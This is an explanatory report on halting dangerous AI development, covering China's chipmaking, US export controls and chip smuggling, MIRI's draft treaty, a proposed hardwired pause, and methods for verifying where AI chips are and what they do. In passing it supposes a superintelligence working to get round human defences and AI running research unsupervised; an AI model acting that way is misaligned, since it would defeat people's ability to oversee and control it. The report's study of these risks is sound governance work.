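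China is further along with DUV. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that production of Chinese machines had begun. Three chipmakers were due to receive the first ones in 2026, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews. With repeated exposures, such machines can make chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, a few years behind those TSMC makes for Nvidia. A month before Li's report, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

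China has also made few AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Even if each had been as fast as an H100, they would have been about 1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and other estimates were higher. Some of Huawei's earlier chips contained processors made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer that had ordered them after one turned up in a Huawei product in 2024.

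### The American rules and their reversals

The US export controls of October 2022 covered both AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could still sell in China, and the US government then restricted some of those too. The government has since loosened and tightened the rules several times.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports to China of the A100, the H100 and equipment for making advanced chips |
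| October 2023 | It adds the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covers some model weights |
| April to July 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, an even weaker chip made for China, then allows it again; it also announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
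| December 2025 | Trump says that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | The government restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule; Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China |

The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions for selling it to China. For example, Nvidia could send no more than half as many there as it sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25 per cent tariff. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

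China's own government then held up many of the chips. It restricted imports to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic processors, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, enough for about four simultaneous training runs on the scale of Grok 4. Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company over an affair with a woman whom the US government is investigating for possible links to chip smuggling and Chinese intelligence.

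Huang had been the best-known opponent of the controls. He argued that they would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). China's handling of the H200 fits his argument only partly. China turned away chips it was allowed to buy, which shows that it wants its own industry, but it already wanted one before 2022. It began recruiting chip engineers from abroad in 2019, the year after Washington started pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales.

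### Smuggling and renting

A buyer in China who cannot get a licence can have chips smuggled in. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate through 2025 is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Single schemes can be very large. In October 2026, a contractor linked to the American server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in a case about $2.5 billion worth of servers that went to China (Holloway, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*). That sum would have bought roughly 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration (BusinessToday, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*).

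Enforcement can be slow, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after the department's monitoring systems flagged possible smuggling. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and officials inspected it the same month. The government has since opened a criminal investigation, but had announced no charges when it made the investigation public. Megaspeed's contracts for Nvidia hardware totaled $13.3 billion, according to Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, though it is not known how much of that hardware, if any, reached China illegally.

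Renting chips abroad used to be simpler, and often legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule departs from that advice. Companies may challenge the rule in court, because BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

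Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 H100s in one data centre or a linked group of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences, unless they are for American companies that meet certain conditions.

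Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 in just over five months. A Chinese company could therefore still train a strong model from a year ago without exceeding the limit, and it could rent more chips in separate, unlinked data centres. But it could not rent enough in one place to train a frontier model. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

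The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new restrictions could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. At the 2025 price of an H100, that is equivalent to 1.4 to 2 million chips, more than all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The forecast suggests that renting chips had become at least as large a gap in the controls as smuggling them, though it comes from only one bank, and some of the lost sales would be to customers with no connection to China.

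These channels probably contributed to recent Chinese models. A study described in the Indian Express found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be exported to China. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, and a developer who rented them abroad before November 2026 may not have broken any rule.

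### What the controls achieved

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to the controls, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres and would have led without any restrictions. But three people told Reuters that the controls had held back Huawei's production of advanced chips and had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years.

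The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, nevertheless trail the best closed ones by only about three to ten months. Distillation and published methods explain part of this, as do smuggled and rented chips. Another part is simple arithmetic. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with n times less compute than the leader has to wait until the requirement has fallen by a factor of n:

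lag = ln(n) / ln(g)

With a sevenfold disadvantage, the lag is 21 months at g = 3, 10 months at g = 10 and just under 6 months at g = 60. The observed lag best fits the high rates that Scher found for developers who are catching up. The formula is crude, since companies divide their compute differently between training and other uses, and the followers' methods may be better or worse than the leaders'. But it shows why denying chips gives such a modest lead. The lag grows only with the logarithm of the disadvantage, so at g = 20, keeping a rival two years behind would take a 400-fold disadvantage in compute.

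The controls were meant to slow one country while everyone else continued, so they are imperfect evidence about whether governments could prevent a dangerous AI. They make prevention look harder in some ways and easier in others. A worldwide ban would have some advantages that the controls lacked. Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy. Under the controls, smugglers and cloud companies could draw on the millions of chips a year that factories were producing for other customers. If governments limited that production or tracked every chip, there would be much less to divert.

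In other respects prevention is much harder. A six-month lead may help a country a great deal in a race, but for prevention it only delays a dangerous AI by six months. A government's commitment to the controls can also weaken easily when its own companies lose money because of them. In four years, the US government reversed its policy on two chips and abandoned a worldwide licensing system that it had never enforced.

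The controls on China suggest that a large industrial state determined to get chips can obtain hundreds of thousands of them despite a ban, but needs a decade or more to replace the supply chain. A smaller country or a private group would have almost no chance of copying Zeiss's mirrors or TSMC's factories. It would depend entirely on chips made by others, so controlling production would be far more effective against it than against China.

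### Are chips AI's uranium?

Supporters of controls often compare AI chips to uranium. Anyone can learn the principles of a nuclear bomb, but few can get the material for one, and supporters hope that chips could limit who can build AI in the same way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms: large amounts of it are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell it, it can be counted, and very few companies produce it. Inspectors can also tell current AI chips from those in phones and laptops, for instance by their high-bandwidth memory.

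Sceptics reply that chips are too useful and too numerous for the comparison to hold. Almost nobody outside a weapons programme needs weapons-grade uranium, whereas the same chip can train a dangerous model, recommend videos or help design a drug. The rule of November 2026 exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what social media users see, so someone has to check that chips rented for recommending videos are used for that. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors have to account for small quantities of a rare material. AI chips are much more common, and companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

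In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also object that falling costs make a policy of keeping AI in few hands harder to enforce every year. The most serious difference between chips and uranium is that physics limits how far better bomb designs can reduce the amount of uranium needed, while no similar limit is known for the compute a dangerous AI would take. A model's weights can also be copied, unlike a bomb.

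Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because most are useful for only a few years, while uranium-235 takes 700 million years to lose half its atoms. If new supplies stopped, the stock of chips would shrink, but too slowly to offset better methods. If half of all chips failed every three years, the world would lose about a fifth of its AI compute each year. But if better methods tripled what each chip could do every year (g = 3), the remaining chips could still do 2.4 times as much as the whole stock could the year before.

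The nuclear comparison works better for chip factories than for chips. Uranium ore is fairly common and power stations use large amounts of uranium as fuel, so efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on enrichment plants, which are few, expensive and hard to build. EUV machines are similar. One company makes them all, only a few hundred exist, and each is about the size of a school bus. Governments could track them much more easily than 20 million chips, but this would only control future chip production, not the chips already in use.

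## What would a prohibition have to contain?

A prohibition has to cover existing and new chips, the training done on them, and research into better methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds inference, because governments may need to stop people from misusing a finished model or letting it do AI research unsupervised.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 is the fullest attempt to turn all this into a treaty. Its fifteen articles borrow heavily from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The drafters call their numbers guesses that negotiators would have to revise, but they give reasons for each choice.

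### The limits on training

Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who wanted to use more than 10^22 FLOP would first have to show officials the code and training data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Governments cannot stop people from running these models, so the limit is meant to stop people from substantially improving them.

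Scher and colleagues propose limiting the compute used to train a model, because operations are fairly easy to count. They would rather limit the model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Their ceiling is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. They did not expect a model of that size to be dangerous with the methods of the time, and they wanted some margin for better methods. They set the lower limit at 10^22 FLOP because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would not reach it by accident.

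The safety margin of a fixed compute ceiling shrinks quickly. Only twelve developers had trained a model at the scale of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2026 achieves what took 10^25 a year earlier. A ceiling that seemed cautious when it was proposed may therefore already be too high.

### The limits on chips

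Every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely. To stop people splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than internet connections outside data centres usually provide.

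The 16-chip limit is a compromise between allowing people to own chips privately and restricting them to what inspectors can find. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, and very few individuals have that many chips. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect any cluster below 100, including one at their own limit, to be quite difficult to find.

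The chip limit also has to be low enough to keep people from exceeding the training limits. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which the paper considers impractically slow. But the same chips would reach the 10^23 limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks. A small group could take a public model and exceed that limit without owning more chips than the agreement allows, and probably only an informant would reveal it.

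Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could buy chips fairly freely, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the machines that make them, because chips last only a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after it left the agreement. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines. According to MIRI, a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

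These rules go further than most proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two cap chip production, and only the MIRI draft controls exports of advanced chips not designed for AI.

### Who would decide

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would keep the limits up to date, and its director could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

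Scher and colleagues chose unanimity partly so that neither government could weaken the agreement under short-term pressure. But unanimity also lets either government block stricter terms. The training ceiling has to come down as methods improve, and a government whose companies were doing well under the old ceiling could refuse to lower it. The council would also have to agree on each surprise inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory.

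If a country broke the agreement, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as an act of aggression.

### Why ban research?

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons to restrict AI research. First, ordinary progress would eventually let people build dangerous AI on home computers, and monitoring data centres would then be pointless. Second, progress can come in jumps, with little warning. They credit the transformer with a sevenfold saving in compute, or about two years of ordinary progress, and Gundlach's experiments suggest that it saved far more in large training runs. Third, somebody might find a different way to build AI that needs few chips from the start.

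The draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, on training across scattered machines, and on better AI chips. Officials would prohibit some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, would remain legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in somebody's code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

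The transformer shows how hard it would be to draw the boundary. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced it, tested it mainly on translation, which an official could easily have classed as a particular use. The experiments also used far too little compute to need permission. These rules could have missed one of the most important advances of the past decade, at least until somebody tried to use it in a larger run.

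The rules would probably restrict people more effectively than ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could track and interview these researchers and place auditors in their companies. Most researchers want a legal job and the respect of their colleagues, so a ban would end most of this work even if enforcement were imperfect. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on an unusual kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic skills in the field.

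A ban would also face legal challenges, at least in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, even someone who has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research is a much larger field than bomb design, and most of it is already public.

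### What would defeat the plan

Scher and colleagues thought that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. It would be much weaker if somebody had already trained a model that could, through inference alone, cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using existing models for. That is harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one, and might be impossible.

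In August 2025 the treaty's drafters judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is less secure now that Anthropic says its model leads a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need much stricter rules on inference than their draft contains.

The authors list several other ways in which the agreement could fail. A government might run a secret project, or a country outside the agreement might build a superintelligence openly. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might abandon the agreement and build a superintelligence themselves. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade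 or more, which would give others far longer to react. The authors let countries keep the chips because they judged that the benefits of existing AI were worth the shorter time to react.

They also say governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. MIRI suggests reaching one in stages, starting with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

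### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* is an interview with two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are bad at some of the operations that training requires.

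In the strictest version, the chip has an approved model's weights built into its circuits and cannot run any other model. Companies already make such chips, but each one soon becomes obsolete as better models come out. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a pause in AI development would remove that drawback.

The plan has an advantage over MIRI's draft because enforcement becomes easier as the old chips wear out. Until then, governments would have to find and monitor most of them. Fithian argues that this is feasible because cheating would have to happen on an enormous scale. He thinks OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and a run of that size would be hard to disguise as some other activity.

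Fithian's argument applies to someone trying to use today's methods to move beyond today's frontier. In the article, which Mint published in English, he and his co-authors acknowledge that better training methods would make cheating easier to hide, and that the length of the pause depends on how fast those methods improve. But they do not ask for limits on research into training methods.

It also matters whether the inference-only chips that factories make can accept new weights. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can be inference. Chips that accepted new weights could do this part, while a much smaller number of old chips calculated the updates. Chips with fixed weights could not be used this way, because they could never run the updated model. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that ways of enforcing rules on the chip itself remain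 largely policy proposals that nobody could yet build. Requiring fixed weights therefore looks both safer and closer to existing technology, though it would permanently tie each chip to one model.

### Shorter, simpler and conditional limits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a much shorter halt. According to Semafor, the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years while developers worked on safety, and companies would meanwhile build more data centres to spread the benefits of existing models.

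Scher and colleagues would prepare for a halt lasting decades. They accept that a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk, but nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligence. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may be too unsafe to trust with it.

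The AI Futures Project has also considered what the United States could do alone, in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest of its four options is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American work. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too, though probably by less.

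Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a simpler treaty in 2023, based on a worldwide cap on the compute used in training. A single number is easier to negotiate than fifteen articles. But unless the treaty also limited research, the cap would have to fall every year, perhaps by a factor of ten, to keep blocking models of the same capability.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes conditional pacing. Its proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed into one of them, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips into safety research or useful products. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

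Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They therefore recommend preparations that would be useful anyway, such as better government testing of models and research into verification. This is sensible if the danger is uncertain, but it works only if officials recognise a threshold in time. Barnett argues that there may be no clear sign of one.

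The companies' own proposals are closer to this than to a ban. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before each training run and allowing a regulator to block the release of a model that proves too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become. Such a limit would address the danger more directly than a FLOP ceiling, but somebody would have to predict a model's intelligence before training it.

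| Proposal | What it forbids | What it permits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP; unmonitored clusters above 16 H100s; research towards superintelligence | Existing models; smaller training runs; AI for particular uses | The United States and China agree, and no existing model is dangerous through inference alone |
| Hardwired pause | Frontier training for about ten years; making chips that can do it | Approved models on inference-only chips | Both countries want a pause, and inspectors can find most existing chips |
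| Plan A | Frontier research for a couple of years | Wider use of existing models, then more cautious development | Both countries cooperate, and a short pause is long enough |
| Compute cap | Training above an agreed limit | Everything below it | Compute is a good guide to danger, and the cap falls as methods improve |
| Conditional pacing | Nothing yet; it discourages some automated research once a company crosses a threshold | Most AI development | Officials recognise the threshold and act in time |

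### What a ban would cost

A ban that lasted decades would delay any benefits of more advanced AI, such as the faster economic growth and cures for diseases that the Institute for Progress mentions. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, and add that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and would mean giving up America's lead in AI. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies these sacrifices.

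Whether a delay is justified depends heavily on the size of the risk. As a rough calculation, suppose a superintelligence would immediately end all deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. Even on this extreme assumption, the delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 per cent should reject the delay, unless they also count future generations. If superintelligence prevented far fewer deaths, a much smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

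Countries would have to give up more if inspectors could not tell what chips were doing. Barnett says that countries might then have to switch their chips off and let rivals confirm it, which would also end the use of existing models. MIRI's draft has the same fallback.

Many people also object to the surveillance. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten was "especially scared" by a suggestion that phone and laptop makers would change their chips to prevent AI training, because he does not want his computer to restrict what he can do with it. MIRI's draft would mostly not affect people like him, since it leaves small clusters unmonitored. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible, and they use this as an argument for restricting research. In effect, they would watch a few thousand researchers closely so that governments never have a reason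 to watch everyone, which works only as long as the research ban holds.

A ban could also concentrate power, because it would give two governments, one of them a dictatorship, control over the world's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence. This reply should persuade people who think a company could keep its superintelligence under control. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could, so their case for the treaty rests mainly on the risk of extinction.

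Existing AI companies could gain power too. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, no newcomer could legally train a model to compete with those that OpenAI and Anthropic already have. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that a hardwired pause could also turn developers into privileged monopolists, and say that governments would have to regulate them.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Later models support her argument, since DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with far less compute. Developers can also improve a model by distilling a stronger one into it or by letting it reason for longer, and both are largely left out of a count of training FLOP.

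A threshold can mistakenly forbid a large but harmless run, such as one for self-driving cars, and MIRI's draft allows exemptions for such cases. It can also allow a small but dangerous run, which is much worse. To guard against this, officials would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and lower the limits if the models were more capable than expected. They would also watch for new ways of prompting old models, since these methods can reveal new abilities without further training.

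These precautions make the threshold less arbitrary, but they cannot reveal what a model trained in secret can do. Hooker's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a compute cap alone. It is a weaker objection to a cap set far below the danger level, which can be useful even if compute predicts danger only roughly.

### Resilience instead of prohibition

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than try to limit who has AI. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because one leak can defeat it. It would also leave many people dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, and deny defenders tools they need. Resilience means improving defences that work regardless of who has the AI. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

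Scher and colleagues reply that defence is sometimes much harder than attack. Releasing a virus may be far cheaper than protecting everyone from it. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers may have better tools for a while. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, with people remaining in control, and resilience is a good answer to the harm such systems could do. It would work much less well against a superintelligence that was trying to get round the defences. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about email filters, but considers such a superintelligence a serious possibility, still needs some way to prevent it.

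Governments can do a good deal of both. The Institute for Progress wants more money for defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and MIRI hopes countries would use a halt to make critical infrastructure more resilient. The two approaches conflict most directly over open weights. Publishing a strong model helps thousands of defenders find and fix their own weaknesses, but also permanently gives the model to anyone who wants to build something more dangerous from it.

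## Would violations be detected?

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another keeps it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the verification of hardware limits into three tasks. Inspectors have to prevent misuse of the chips they already monitor, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing chips that are not monitored.

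Koopmanschap and Barten say that a measure reaches its enforcement breaking point when the computing power needed for a violation becomes too small for the measure to work. Suppose satellites can find a data centre with 10,000 chips but not one with 1,000. They can detect violations as long as a dangerous AI takes 10,000 chips to build, but not once better methods cut the requirement to 1,000.

The two authors expect the search for existing chips to fail first. At a monitored site, inspectors can check each chip and have the whole building's power cut if they still have doubts. This works for 100 chips as well as for 100,000, although it costs more as the number of sites grows. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track each one to its destination, or halt production if they lost track. But hidden chips could be in any building, and the smaller the site, the larger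 the number of ordinary buildings that look like it.

The paper covers specialised AI chips but not gaming cards. It leaves out legal and political obstacles and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones may therefore be harder than the paper suggests.

### Finding the chips

Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they could support about seven Grok 4-scale training runs at once, though they are unlikely to be in one place.

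Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. It looked only for the largest sites and used public sources, so governments could find many more. For instance, they could order chip companies to hand over their sales records, though those would not show where smugglers later took the chips.

Some ways of checking a chip's location are cheap. A trusted server can send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. If a chip stops replying, inspectors know that something may be wrong, but not where the chip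 is.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes simpler checks, such as inspecting data centres by video and asking owners to return particular chips at short notice. An owner who had secretly resold the chips could not return them. The paper recommends these checks for export controls and says they would also test methods for a later treaty.

To find undeclared sites, governments would have to rely partly on satellites. These seem reliable for data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A building with 10,000 chips needs cooling equipment that is unusual for its size, but one with 1,000 may need no more than a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

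Electricity records also become less informative as data centres get smaller. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones, especially if they have informants. A site that a state was hiding would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

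### How long detection would work

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 4×10^18 operations a second, or about 1.3×10^26 in a year. They would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose in about three days. If 1.3×10^26 FLOP is the largest run that a builder could carry out unnoticed, it is the value of C in the earlier duration formula, t = ln(R/C) / ln(g). With a requirement (R) of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the Grok 4 run, and a tenfold yearly fall in that requirement (g = 10), the result is

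t = ln(5×10^26 / 1.3×10^26) / ln(10) ≈ 0.6 years

The table gives the results for other sites, with the same R.

| Largest site that could escape detection (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in a year | Years of protection at g = 3 | At g = 10 | At g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2×10^23 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.3×10^24 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.3×10^25 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.3×10^26 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
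| 100,000 | 1.3×10^27 | None | None | None |

A treaty that limits private clusters to 16 chips protects for 3.4 years at g = 10 only if inspectors can find every larger cluster. If they can find only clusters with more than 10,000 chips, it protects for seven months. Each tenfold reduction in the size of the smallest cluster they can find adds ln(10)/ln(g) years, or about two years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10.

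The results also depend on R. If a dangerous AI takes 10^28 FLOP, inspectors who can find only sites above 10,000 chips would have 1.9 years at g = 10 and 4 years at g = 3. If it takes 10^26 FLOP, a site of that size could already train one. The table assumes that somebody has assembled an undetected site of the given size and has the skill to use it. Almost no one except states and large companies could do this with 10,000 chips.

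### Breakout time

A government might also break an agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using known chips. Its breakout time is how long it would then need to build what the agreement forbids. If China could pool its companies' roughly one million H100-equivalents, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take about nine and a half months. Connecting the chips, preparing the data and making trial runs would add to both figures.

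Detection is useful only if other countries can notice a violation and stop it within the breakout time. If a government expels inspectors, other countries notice immediately, but they have only two weeks to agree on a response. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about four years to complete the same training run with today's methods. Inspectors could take a year or two to find the site and still leave time to stop the run, unless better training methods had shortened it.

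Negotiators could choose a breakout time first and then set the limits to match, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country a year away from having enough material for a bomb. They could lengthen the breakout time by destroying chips or spreading them over many sites. They might also have to restrict existing models, because a strong AI model, unlike a partial stock of uranium, can help its owner develop a stronger one. Even a model that is harmless in itself could therefore shorten the breakout time too much.

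### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre know where the chips are, but they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Inspections and rough power measurements are ready, but the methods that would be most useful for a treaty are mostly at an early stage.

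| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether the chips are there, and whether they are switched on | Ready |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much the chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training | Ready for rough estimates; experimental for recognising training |
| Network recording and rerunning | Whether the chips did the work that the owner declared | Pilot projects |
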